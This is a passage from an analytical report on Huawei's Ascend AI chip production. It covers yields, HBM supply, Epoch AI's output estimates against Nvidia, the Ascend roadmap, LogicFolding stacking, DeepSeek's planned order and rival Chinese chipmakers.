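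SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI. The TSMC process that Nvidia chose for its next generation, Rubin, fits 224 million. A teardown of a Huawei phone processor made with N+3 showed that SMIC had improved its transistor density, but the chip was still significantly less energy-efficient than chips from foreign factories (Lee, 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*).

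Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own extreme ultraviolet machines until after 2030. Until then, it thinks SMIC will stay at about the density of a 5-nanometre process, with TSMC's best process always about twice as dense.

### Working out the yield

The yields given earlier for the Ascend 950's dies come from a simple formula. If fatal defects fall at random across a wafer, with an average of D per square millimetre, the share of dies with no defect is

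yield = exp(−D × area)

In Epoch AI's example, 70% of the dies for a 137 mm² phone chip work. The defect density is therefore D = −ln(0.7) / 137 = 0.0026 per mm², or one fatal defect for every 384 mm². An 800 mm² die has 2.08 defects on average, so its yield is exp(−2.08), or about 12%. Equivalently, the large die covers the area of 5.84 phone dies, all of which must be free of defects, and 0.7 to the power of 5.84 is also about 12%.

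The result depends heavily on the assumed 70%.

| Yield at 137 mm² (phone chip) | Yield at 400 mm² (Ascend 950 die) | Yield at 800 mm² |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 2% |
| 70% | 35% | 12% |
| 90% | 74% | 54% |

Splitting a chip into small dies helps Huawei a great deal if the manufacturing process produces many defects, but much less if it produces few. Nvidia's chips are made on a process with few defects, which is why it can build each Blackwell chip from two dies of around 800 mm².

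In the middle case, a wafer has room for about 143 dies of 400 mm², of which about 50 work. Each Ascend 950 needs two dies, so a wafer yields about 25 chips, and a million chips take about 40,000 wafers. Huawei would need fewer wafers if it also used partly faulty dies.

### Memory and packaging

HBM takes more steps to make than ordinary memory. The manufacturer makes memory dies, grinds them thin and runs copper connections through them, then stacks 8 or 12 of them. One bad die or connection can ruin the whole stack.

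CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only beginning to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's estimates that CXMT was starting 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 and will reach 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. A smaller company, XMC, also makes HBM, and Epoch AI assumes it produces a tenth as much as CXMT.

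CXMT is probably better at making memory stacks of eight dies than stacks of twelve, which would explain why Huawei lists a 96 GB version of the 950DT alongside the 144 GB one. The chip has four stacks, and four shorter stacks of 24 GB each would match the 96 GB and full 4 TB/s that Huawei lists. Switching off one stack in the 144 GB version would leave 108 GB and reduce memory speed by a quarter.

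A packaging company then places the compute dies and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon with very fine copper wiring. An ordinary circuit board can't carry thousands of connections so close together. Epoch AI considers packaging a Chinese strength because firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have done this kind of work for foreign customers for decades. But a mistake at this stage can waste working compute dies and memory. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of packages succeed.

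### Foreign parts in earlier chips

A teardown of the 910C, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, found compute dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020, but Epoch AI says Huawei obtained about $500 million worth of TSMC wafers in 2024 through another company, Sophgo. Chinese buyers also stockpiled about 13 million HBM stacks in the last months of 2024, before the American restrictions on HBM took effect.

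Epoch AI estimates how much of this memory Huawei had left at the start of 2026:

1. Thirteen million stacks of 16 GB hold 208 million GB. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of this, or 166 million GB.
2. A 910C has 128 GB, but with one package in five failing, Huawei uses up 160 GB for each chip that works. The older 910B takes half as much.
3. By the end of 2025, Huawei had made about 610,000 910Cs and 300,000 910Bs from these supplies, which used up 122 million GB.
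4. The remaining 45 million GB is enough for 280,000 more 910Cs.

Epoch AI adds 150,000 for HBM that it thinks Huawei obtained through smugglers in 2025, and expects all of this memory to run out in 2026. Huawei can't easily put the old stacks into the 950DT because they are too small and too slow.

### The estimate for 2026

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Epoch AI bases the estimate on how many chips each source can supply with memory.

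Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, which are a chip's peak arithmetic speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100. For the Ascend 950, it compares FP8 speeds, which gives a ratio of 0.51. The 910C has no FP8 arithmetic, so Epoch AI compares 16-bit speeds. The totals imply a ratio of about 0.79 for each 910C. The last column below is calculated from these two ratios.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
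|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Chinese, probably not HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Nvidia's 5.9 million chips come to 23 million H100-equivalents, so Huawei's output is a little under 4% of Nvidia's in computing power. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips, and each has on average less than a sixth of the computing power. Huawei's share would reach 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals.

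The table also shows how much Huawei still depended on foreign memory. Chips with foreign memory account for more than 40% of the year's computing power, mostly through the older 910C, while those with Chinese HBM account for about 14%. The 910C also counts for more than its successor, the 950, by this measure, because it contains more silicon and Epoch AI uses a different number format to compare each chip with the H100. A lab that trains in FP8 would rate the 950 higher.

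Nor does the count include software or networks. It describes what the chips could do if their arithmetic units were always busy.

### Output with Chinese HBM alone

In the long term, Huawei's output in 2026 matters less than what it can keep making after the stockpile runs out. Epoch AI therefore runs a second calculation that leaves out foreign HBM and the non-HBM memory in the 950PR. It assumes that Huawei gets all of XMC's HBM, and that its share of CXMT's falls from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as Cambricon, Alibaba and other Chinese chip designers compete for it.

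On these assumptions, Huawei's output rises from about 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 to just under a million in 2028. Nvidia's grows to nearly 100 million over the same period, so Huawei's stays at or below about 1% of Nvidia's.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei with Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Arithmetic speed per GB of HBM | 2.7× | 9× |
| **Total arithmetic speed** | **about 200×** | **about 100×** |
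| Memory speed per GB of HBM | 0.96× | 2.9× |
| **Total memory speed** | **71×** | **32×** |

Huawei's main problem in 2026 is a shortage of memory. By 2028 CXMT should have much more memory, but Nvidia will pair each gigabyte with far more computing power than Huawei can. Extra memory will therefore help Huawei less than it would in 2026.

Huawei's share is larger for memory bandwidth than for arithmetic, at 1.4% of Nvidia's total in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028. Bandwidth is a better guide to how many users the chips could serve in decode. Adding the 950PRs, the 910Cs and the DTs with smuggled memory would raise the 2026 share to between 5% and 6%. Huawei's output would therefore fall less far short for an operator that mostly serves long conversations than the arithmetic figures suggest.

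Smuggling wouldn't close the gap either. In one Epoch AI scenario, Huawei smuggles in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as its Chinese suppliers provide, which would raise its output to about 11% of Nvidia's. That much HBM would cost more than $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte, which Epoch AI calls implausible.

A rougher calculation for 2030 assumes that China's memory makers increase HBM wafer starts 18-fold from the end of 2026. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, about 12% to 18% of Nvidia's estimated output in 2028. The calculation also relies on specifications for the Ascend 980 that Huawei hasn't announced, so it is useful mainly for showing that even a huge expansion in memory wouldn't be enough by itself to match Nvidia's output.

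### How much the assumptions matter

Assumptions about timing affect Epoch AI's estimate of Chinese HBM production the most. Epoch AI treats CXMT's 30,000 wafers a month as the rate at the end of 2026, and allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing a chip. Chips finished in 2026 therefore use wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026, when CXMT was still making far fewer. At a constant 30,000 a month, CXMT would have started 360,000 wafers in that period, but with a steady increase the number is closer to 100,000. Epoch AI says the two timing assumptions together cut its 2026 estimate for Chinese HBM by a factor of four. Even with four times as many chips, Huawei's output using Chinese HBM would be only about 2% of Nvidia's output.

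The smuggling estimate is much weaker evidence. Epoch AI infers the quantities from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory, and calls the result speculative. Epoch also assumes that memory is the bottleneck through 2028, so the figures are upper limits if SMIC or the packaging companies can't keep up.

Half of the 1.5 million chips are 950PRs, and that number comes from a report of what Huawei planned to ship. Epoch AI notes that its total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips, but both numbers may come from the same plans inside Huawei. Epoch AI's figure of 800,000 for 2025 has better support, because the market research firm IDC counted 812,000 Huawei cards shipped that year.

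An earlier estimate for 2026 was much lower. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* relays a September 2025 Bloomberg report, whose sources said Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and to have up to 1.6 million dies, including existing stock, for all its Ascend chips. At two dies per chip, that is enough for at most 800,000 chips, of which only about 200,000 would be other Ascend models.

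| Ascend chips in 2026 | Epoch AI | Bloomberg's sources |
|---|---|---|
| 910C | 430,000 | 600,000 |
| Others | 1,070,000 | up to 200,000 |
| Total | 1,500,000 | up to 800,000 |

Bloomberg and Epoch AI largely agree on the 910C. Bloomberg's sources put production at about 900,000 for 2025 and 2026 combined, while Epoch AI estimates just over a million, with more of them in 2025. They disagree about the Ascend 950. Epoch AI's estimate is probably closer because it is more recent and accounts for the 950PR's cheaper memory, which allows Huawei to make many more chips. With Bloomberg's lower numbers, Huawei's output would be about 2.5% of Nvidia's instead of 4%.

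### Ascend 960 and 970 against Rubin and Feynman

Huawei plans to release a new generation of AI chips every year and expects each to double the arithmetic speed of the one before. The table compares its roadmap with Nvidia's.

| Chip | Expected | Manufacturing process | FP4, PFLOPS | Memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | 2026 | SMIC N+3 | 2 | 4 TB/s |
| Ascend 960DT | early 2027 | SMIC N+3 | 4 | 9.6 TB/s |
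| Ascend 970 | late 2028 | probably SMIC N+4 | 8 | 14.4 TB/s |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | – | – | – |
| Ascend 990 | 2030 | first Ascend with stacked logic | – | – |
| Nvidia B300 | on sale | TSMC, 4 nm class | 13.5 | 8 TB/s |
| Nvidia Rubin | second half of 2026 | TSMC N3P | 35 | 22 TB/s |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra | 2028 | – | about 38 | about 31 TB/s |
| Nvidia Feynman | 2028 | TSMC A16, stacked logic | – | – |

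The Rubin Ultra figures are Epoch AI's median guesses. The chip could be up to twice as fast as Rubin, and Nvidia is reportedly considering giving it much less memory than first planned because HBM is scarce everywhere.

A chip designer can add computing power by fitting more transistors into each square millimetre, making each die larger, or putting more dies into a package, and these gains multiply. Nvidia can do all three, but Huawei has little to gain from higher transistor density. The Ascend 960 uses the same N+3 process as the 950, and N+4 should be only about 20% denser.

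This makes Huawei's roadmap very demanding for the companies that package its chips. The 970 is supposed to be four times as fast as the 950. If denser transistors provide a factor of 1.2, other changes have to provide the remaining factor of 3.3. If that came entirely from more silicon, the 970 would need about 2,700 mm² of compute dies, or nearly seven dies of the 950's size. A better core design or higher clock speed would reduce the area needed somewhat.

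A package with more parts is also more likely to fail. Suppose attaching each part works 98% of the time. A package with two compute dies and four memory stacks then succeeds 89% of the time. With seven dies and eight stacks, the success rate falls to 74%, and each failure wastes much more silicon.

Nvidia's packages are growing too. For 2026, TSMC plans packages 5.5 times the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once, rising to 9.5 times in 2027 and 14 times in 2028. Feynman will also reportedly have two layers of transistors on a 1.6-nanometre-class process. Epoch AI estimates that this would give it over 500 million transistors per square millimetre of chip surface, compared with 137 million for N+4. Nvidia's density advantage would grow from about twofold to nearly fourfold while its packages also get larger.

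According to Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's best chip will go from about 7 times the FP4 speed of Huawei's best to about 17.5 times by 2027. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, will be the first Ascend chip to come close to the B200, which Nvidia launched in late 2024. Epoch AI therefore expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030.

### The Ascend 960DT moves to early 2027

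Huawei has since brought the Ascend 960 forward. In April, a slide from Huawei (2026) still put the chip in the fourth quarter of 2027. In his September 2026 keynote, Wang said the 960DT would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, and the 960PR in the third quarter, one quarter early, according to the Chinese news site Caijing. TechNode and a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, *China's Huawei Sets 2027 Launch For New AI Chips* (2026), give the same dates.

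Huawei has changed its schedule, but the new date is still only a plan, and "ready" could mean anything from the first working chips to large deliveries. Huawei did bring forward its plan for the 950DT earlier in 2026, which makes the new date more believable.

Epoch AI's timeline puts the gap between individual Nvidia and Huawei chips in 2027 at 17.5 times, apparently by dividing Rubin's 35 PFLOPS by the Ascend 950's 2. If the 960DT arrives on time with 4 PFLOPS, the gap for most of 2027 will be 8.75 times instead, only a little wider than the 6.75 times between the B300 and the 950. This would be the biggest change to the timeline. The longer-term lag stays about the same because it depends on the 970, which Huawei still plans for 2028. At FP8, the 960DT only matches Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

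The earlier date may not increase Huawei's total output. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) lists the 960DT with 288 GB of memory. The chip has three times the memory of the 96 GB version of the 950DT but only twice the arithmetic speed.

| What Huawei could build from 1 million GB of HBM | 950DT, 96 GB | 960DT, 288 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,400 | 3,500 |
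| FP8 arithmetic | 10.4 EFLOPS | 6.9 EFLOPS |
| Total memory speed | 42 PB/s | 33 PB/s |

As long as the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits production, each gigabyte used in a 960DT instead of a 950DT reduces the total computing power Huawei can produce. A 960DT with 192 GB would match the 950DT's computing power per gigabyte. The 960DT doesn't save SMIC's capacity either, since doubling the speed on the same process probably takes about twice as much silicon.

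Individual customers would still benefit, because a training run would need half as many chips for the same peak speed, and so would have fewer network links and fewer failures. But the DT is the version that needs the fastest memory, and Huawei is launching it before the PR this time. Either Huawei expects its HBM supply to improve quickly, or the first deliveries will be small. SETN cites experts who attribute the reduced size of the Atlas 960 supernode to shortages of HBM and manufacturing capacity, which would fit with small first deliveries.

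### LogicFolding

Huawei plans to get around SMIC's limits by stacking one layer of logic on top of another. Richard Yu, who runs its consumer business, acknowledged that the company has limited access to advanced processes, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Huawei Highlights Continuous Innovation, Securing Competitive Edge Through Technological Breakthroughs* (2026). He Tingbo, the head of Huawei's semiconductor business, presented the technique as LogicFolding in May 2026. It is part of what Huawei calls the Tau Scaling Law, after the Greek letter engineers use for delay. The idea is to make chips faster by reducing the time signals spend travelling instead of shrinking the transistors.

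Folding a circuit puts about half of it on each of two stacked dies. The transistors stay the same size, but each square millimetre of the chip has two layers of them. Splitting a square block of logic evenly between two layers also makes its sides and its longest wires 29% shorter. The delay in a plain wire grows with the square of its length, because a longer wire has more resistance and more charge to move, so the delay on those wires falls by half. In practice, designers place small amplifiers called buffers along long wires to limit the delay. Shorter wires need fewer buffers, which saves space and power.

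The two dies need so many connections between them that the solder bumps used to join the layers in HBM are too big and too far apart. Huawei relies on hybrid bonding, which presses two polished dies together so that tiny copper pads on their surfaces fuse directly. Epoch AI notes that the Chinese memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding in its flash memory, and that China can still import most of the machines for it. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch company that makes these machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. This is consistent with preparations for LogicFolding, although memory makers also buy the machines.

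### The first folded phone chip

Huawei launched the first chip with LogicFolding, the Kirin 9050 Pro, in a folding phone on 7 September 2026 (Li and Ma, 2026, *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip*). Huawei had described the design in a paper in July (Deng, 2026, *Huawei’s new Kirin processor first to use LogicFolding tech, firm says*). In the Mate 90 series, launched on 1 October, only the most expensive of the three main models has the LogicFolding chip (Chu, 2026, *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones*). This may mean the chip is still expensive or hard to make in large numbers, though phone makers often reserve their best processor for the top model.

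Huawei reports that folding increased the number of transistors per square millimetre by 54%, reduced power by 41% and raised the top clock speed by 13%. The chip can't achieve the power saving and the higher clock speed at the same time. Huawei measured the power saving by comparing the new chip at 2.5 GHz and 0.9 volts with the old one at 2.75 GHz and 1.1 volts. It measured the higher clock speed with the new chip at 1.1 volts.

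A chip's power is roughly proportional to its clock speed times the square of its voltage. Changing from the old settings to the new ones would therefore cut any chip's power by about 39%, which is nearly all of the 41% saving. The saving can be credited to folding only if the chip does the same work at the lower settings, as Huawei says it does. Huawei also advertises 42% higher performance for the folding phone and 31% for the Mate 90 series, but these figures are even harder to interpret because they include software and other hardware changes.

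It is also unclear how much logic Huawei has folded. A teardown found that the lower die consists mostly of cache and input/output circuits (Downing, 2026, *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*). *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* (Bùi) compares the chip to 3D V-Cache, a method of stacking extra cache on a processor that AMD has sold since 2022. Stacking cache is much easier than splitting a fast arithmetic circuit across two dies. Epoch AI likewise says that Huawei folded only the most critical parts of the chip. The Kirin 9050 Pro therefore shows that Huawei's partners can bond two dies in a commercial product, but it is much weaker evidence that they could fold the cores of an AI chip.

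### Why Ascend has to wait until 2030

Epoch AI interprets Huawei's roadmap to mean that the Ascend 960, 970 and 980 won't use LogicFolding. The Ascend 990 would be the first Ascend chip to use it, in 2030, after several generations of phone chips had done so.

Yield is a large part of the reason. A stack works only if both dies do. At the defect density in the earlier example, 49% of stacks of two 137 mm² dies would work, compared with about 12% for two 400 mm² dies and between 1% and 2% for two 800 mm² dies. These figures don't account for bonding failures.

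Huawei could avoid part of this loss by testing the dies first and bonding only the good ones. But the machines that Epoch AI considers most important for LogicFolding bond entire wafers together, including the bad dies. Bonding whole wafers is probably easier to justify for a phone chip, where half of the stacks still work.

Heat is another obstacle. A phone chip uses perhaps 10 watts, while an Ascend chip uses hundreds, and in a stack the heat from one die has to pass through the other or leave through the package below. Large dies also warp more, which makes it harder to line up the copper pads. Huawei sells tens of millions of phones, so its manufacturing partners get far more practice from Kirin chips than they could from Ascend.

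Stacking also leaves a chip with fewer connections to memory and the network for each arithmetic unit, which is a bigger problem for AI chips than for phones. HBM and network links connect along the edges of the compute die. Doubling the die's length and width makes room for four times as many arithmetic units but only twice as many connections. A second layer of logic adds more arithmetic units without lengthening the edges. Huawei proposes bonding memory directly above or below the logic, so that data can pass through the whole face of the die. The logic would then heat the memory, which works less reliably when hot.

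Huawei's density targets for its Kirin chips suggest gradual progress followed by a jump. Each target is the total number of transistors in a stack divided by the area the stack covers.

| Year | Million transistors per mm² |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 155 |
| 2026 | 238 |
| 2030 | 292 |
| 2031 | 400 |

Two full layers at the 2025 density would give 310 million, so the slow rise to 2030 probably means that Huawei will fold a little more of the chip each year. To reach the 400 million planned for 2031, Huawei will need another change, such as a third layer or a denser process. A third layer is much harder because the middle die needs connections through its own silicon, and American controls cover some of the equipment for making them. Huawei describes the 2031 target as equivalent to a 1.4-nanometre process, but the equivalence is only in density. Epoch AI expects such a chip to use more power and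 cost more than a true 1.4-nanometre one. Nvidia's Feynman would have passed 500 million by 2028.

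## Buyers and rival Chinese suppliers

Huawei can't fill all its orders, so Chinese AI companies also buy from about ten smaller chipmakers, and some design their own chips. Estimates of how much each company supplies differ widely because analysts count different things.

### Market shares in 2025 and 2026

IDC put shipments of accelerator cards in China at about 4 million in 2025, according to *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half*, a Reuters report published in Khaleej Times. Nvidia supplied 2.2 million of them, Chinese companies 1.65 million and AMD 160,000. TrendForce, a research firm in Taipei, instead estimates shares of the AI server market. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported those estimates in June. In August, TrendForce (2026) also published a forecast for high-end AI chips alone.

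| Estimate | What it covers | Foreign suppliers | Chinese suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC, 2025 | Cards shipped | 59% | 41% |
| TrendForce, 2025 | AI servers | 34% | 66% |
| TrendForce, forecast for 2026 | AI servers | 21% | 79% |
| TrendForce, forecast for 2026 | High-end AI chips | just over 10% | nearly 90% |

The two estimates for 2025 seem to disagree mainly about Nvidia. If IDC's 1.65 million Chinese cards made up TrendForce's 66% of the market, foreign companies would have shipped about 850,000 cards, instead of the almost 2.4 million in IDC's estimate. TrendForce may leave out cheaper Nvidia cards that don't go into AI servers, or it may measure the market by value instead of units. Deng doesn't specify which.

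Counting cards also hides large differences in performance. Huawei's 910C has more than five times the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H20, but the H20 has faster memory. Huawei had about 20% of the cards in IDC's count. If many of Nvidia's cards were H20s, Huawei's share of total arithmetic speed would be much higher than 20%, but its share of total memory speed would not.

DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* uses a narrower definition. It expects Chinese companies to ship 2.12 million high-end cloud accelerators in 2026, 136% more than in 2025, with Huawei supplying over half. This implies about 900,000 in 2025, little more than half of IDC's count of Chinese cards. DIGITIMES puts the Chinese companies' share of the world market at only about 13%.

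Huang gives the most extreme figure, saying Nvidia's share in China has fallen to zero, according to Tom's Hardware. He presumably means current sales of AI accelerators, but even then zero is hard to reconcile with TrendForce's 21% for foreign suppliers unless nearly all of that 21% is AMD or cards that Nvidia doesn't count. Still, the estimates show Chinese suppliers gaining quickly, with Huawei the largest of them.

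The best available revenue figure is Huawei's own forecast of $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, also reported by Tom's Hardware. With Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips, the average would be $8,000 a chip, which seems plausible for a mix that is mostly the cheaper 950PR.

### DeepSeek's plan for Inner Mongolia

In early September 2026, Bloomberg cited unnamed people familiar with the plan as saying that DeepSeek would install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia (Сизов, 2026, *DeepSeek планує велике замовлення на чіпи штучного інтелекту від Huawei*, in Ukrainian). DeepSeek didn't respond to Bloomberg's questions, and Huawei had no immediate comment.

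The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* places the site in Ulanqab and puts its size at roughly one gigawatt. Part of it could open in late 2027 or early 2028. Neither DeepSeek nor Huawei has announced a signed contract.

Outlook Business describes the 160,000 chips as only part of the capacity DeepSeek wants in the region, and the power figures support this. At 950 watts each, the chips would draw 152 megawatts. At 2 kilowatts per chip, including servers, networking and cooling, the total would be 320 megawatts, about a third of a gigawatt.

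The price is less certain than the number of chips. AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026) gives $2.56 billion, or $16,000 a chip, an estimate relayed from a Taiwanese news site. Bloomberg's report gave no price. At the $20,000 a chip that Epoch AI assumes, the order would cost $3.2 billion. Huawei has raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, and if $16,000 was the price before that increase, the order would cost about $4.1 billion.

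The cluster's effective size would depend on whether it is measured by arithmetic speed or memory. The table compares the cluster with Nvidia's H100 and B300, using the 950DT's advertised arithmetic speed and the 96 GB of memory in the version Huawei lists.

| 160,000 Ascend 950DTs | Total | Equivalent in H100s | Equivalent in B300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 arithmetic | 160 EFLOPS | about 81,000 | about 36,000 |
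| Memory speed | 640 PB/s | about 191,000 | 80,000 |
| Memory capacity | 15.4 PB | about 192,000 | about 53,000 |

In arithmetic speed, the cluster would equal about 81,000 H100s, or 74,000 at the lower speed Huawei gives for the chips in its Atlas 950 cabinets. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, which would match the 81,000 figure about every 31 hours. But Bloomberg's sources said DeepSeek wanted the chips for running its models, and decode depends heavily on memory. For that work, the cluster would probably be closer to 191,000 H100s, if the software can keep so many chips busy. It would have 1,250 times as many chips as the 128-chip system behind DeepSeek's December figures.

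### Why delivery could take more than a year

The order equals half of the 320,000 DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and two thirds of the 240,000 that don't depend on smuggled memory. Bloomberg's sources similarly said that shortages of memory and other components would limit production to the low hundreds of thousands in 2026. Huawei also has other customers to supply, so the sources expected delivery to DeepSeek to take more than a year.

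DeepSeek wanted more chips than Huawei could provide. It asked Chinese officials to get Huawei to deliver faster, according to Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026). If this is right, working closely with Huawei on software hasn't been enough to put DeepSeek ahead of other buyers.

The slow delivery fits the site's opening date, but it also means the chips may be a generation old by then. Huawei now plans to have the Ascend 960DT ready in early 2027, and DeepSeek could well end up with chips from both generations.

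One of Bloomberg's sources said DeepSeek had no current plans to train on the 950DT. Two months later, Chinese media reported that the company would train V5 on Ascend chips in 2027. DeepSeek may have changed its plans, it may intend to train somewhere else or on the 960DT, or one of the reports may be wrong. In any case, the Inner Mongolia order isn't evidence that DeepSeek is ready to train without Nvidia.

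### Where Ascend chips are already running

Huawei says it has deployed more than 1,000 supernodes built from 910C chips, the largest known deployment figure, which TechNode also reports. At 384 chips each, 1,000 supernodes would contain 384,000 chips, or about 300,000 H100-equivalents. That is nearly four times the computing power of the planned cluster in Inner Mongolia, although spread over many customers. Those chips would also be more than a third of all the 910Cs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to have made by the end of 2026.

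Installation seems to be speeding up. Huawei's totals imply about 45 new supernodes a month between September 2025 and July 2026, and about 125 a month over the following two months. The totals are rounded minimums from the seller, though, and they don't show how heavily the machines are used.

Few customers have disclosed the size of their clusters. China Telecom trained Xing 4 on 8,192 910C chips. Meituan said in June that it had trained a model on 50,000 domestic chips, according to Outlook Business, but hasn't named their maker. If they were 910Cs, they would fill about 130 supernodes. Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, has finished a data centre designed for Chinese processors.

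Shortly before DeepSeek released V4, Liu reported in *DeepSeek’s New AI Model Will Be a Victory for Huawei* that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered hundreds of thousands of Huawei's 950PR chips, and that the price had risen 20% within weeks. After the release, the three companies approached Huawei about buying more, according to three people cited in Reuters' *China Tech Firms Scramble for Huawei AI Chips after DeepSeek V4 Launch* (2026). Cloud companies that rent out GPUs were also interested.

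The Deep Dive's *Huawei Eyes $12 Billion in AI Chip Revenue* says ByteDance committed more than $5.6 billion in 2026, up from almost nothing and nearly half of Huawei's forecast AI chip revenue. At an average of $8,000 a chip, that would buy 700,000 chips, almost as many as all the 950PRs Huawei planned to ship. That can't be right if Alibaba and Tencent are also getting large numbers. ByteDance may be paying for complete servers and networks, or spreading the purchases over a longer period.

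Sales abroad appear to be small. Bloomberg's sources said Huawei was trying to export modest quantities of the 950DT, and every chip it exports is one fewer for customers like DeepSeek. Huawei Cloud also plans to rent out Ascend 950 clusters in other countries. Renting would let Huawei move the capacity to Chinese users if foreign demand is weak, at least where the chips are in China.

### What the rivals build

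Huawei shipped about half of the Chinese cards in IDC's count for 2025. *Nvidia's Dominance in China Erodes As Domestic Chipmakers Enjoy Bigger Share* gives figures for the next six companies. Some are percentages, which the table converts to numbers of cards.

| Company | Cards shipped in 2025 | What it builds |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 812,000 | Ascend accelerators, networks and complete supernodes |
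| T-Head | 265,000 | Accelerators for its parent company, Alibaba, and outside customers |
| Kunlunxin | 116,000 | Accelerators, originally for its parent company, Baidu |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | Accelerators for any cloud company |
| Hygon | about 82,000 | Server processors and accelerators |
| MetaX | about 66,000 | GPUs |
| Iluvatar CoreX | about 50,000 | GPUs for training and inference |

Cambricon grew out of research at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Huawei used Cambricon's designs in its phone chips before developing its own, and the two former partners now compete. TrendForce names Cambricon and Huawei as the leading domestic suppliers, even though Alibaba's T-Head shipped more than twice as many cards as Cambricon in 2025. This is probably because TrendForce puts chips designed by internet companies in a separate category, which it expects to take 23% of the server market in 2026,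 up from 20%.

Tencent has taken a different route from Alibaba and Baidu by investing in an independent chipmaker, Enflame, which makes accelerators for data centres. Enflame can also sell to Tencent's competitors, which helps it spread its design costs, but they may hesitate to rely on a company that Tencent backs.

Moore Threads makes GPUs that can handle graphics as well as AI. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 1.736 billion yuan ($257 million), more than in all of 2025, according to Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026). Gross profit was 57% of revenue, so customers are paying well above what the chips cost to make, and the company nearly eliminated its net loss. But at that rate, its annual revenue would be only about 4% of what Huawei expects from AI chips.

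Of the smaller companies, Iluvatar CoreX has made the boldest performance claim, relayed by DIGITIMES, comparing its Tiangai 300 with Nvidia's H200. The H200 is an H100 with larger and faster memory, so it is hard to match. But a chip can win a few chosen tests and still be slower on most models, so a buyer would need to know the number format, the number of simultaneous users and which software ran on the Nvidia chip. Iluvatar also shipped only about one card for every 44 of Nvidia's in 2025, so even a clear technical win would make little difference to China's supply unless the company expanded enormously.

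### Supernodes from other companies

Other companies are also trying to make up for slower chips by connecting more of them. *Supernodes hold promise to break China’s AI bottlenecks* (Cao, 2026) reports that Biren, another GPU designer, was among the companies that showed supernodes in Shanghai in July. Morgan Stanley analysts saw competition shifting from individual chips to shared memory, reliability and the links between chips.

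Alibaba Cloud's Panjiu supernode, introduced in 2025, holds 128 accelerators in one cabinet. Sugon, a maker of servers and supercomputers, followed that year with the scaleX640, which fits 640 into one. Huawei's Atlas 950 has 64 per cabinet. Packing chips closely shortens the links, so more of them can be copper, but concentrates the heat. Alibaba and Sugon designed their machines to accept accelerators from more than one company, while Huawei's supernodes use only its own Ascend chips.

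The number of chips in these machines is a poor guide to how useful they are, because much depends on the network and on how often the machine fails, as with the Atlas 950. Chen Daliang, who runs the computing provider Suanova, told Cao that putting enough GPUs together was "definitely not" sufficient to make a supernode.

### The cost of incompatible chips

Nearly every chipmaker has its own programming platform. Huawei has CANN, Cambricon has NeuWare, Moore Threads has MUSA and MetaX has MACA. Several imitate CUDA's commands, which makes it easier to get a program running, but a kernel tuned for one chip will rarely be fast on another.

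Suppose a lab's model needs 40 special kernels, and an engineer takes a week to write, test and tune each one for a given chip. Supporting one chip takes 40 weeks of work, and supporting five takes 200. The lab also has to check that the model gives the same answers on all five chips, and repeat part of this work for its next model.

A large seller can spread the cost of porting models over more cards. Huawei shipped about 16 times as many cards as Iluvatar in 2025, so if porting a model costs the same for either chip, the cost per card was about 16 times as high for Iluvatar. Labs therefore have a reason to support Huawei's Ascend chips first, which makes them more attractive to the next buyer. A small chipmaker has to do the porting itself or make its chip work as much like Nvidia's as possible.

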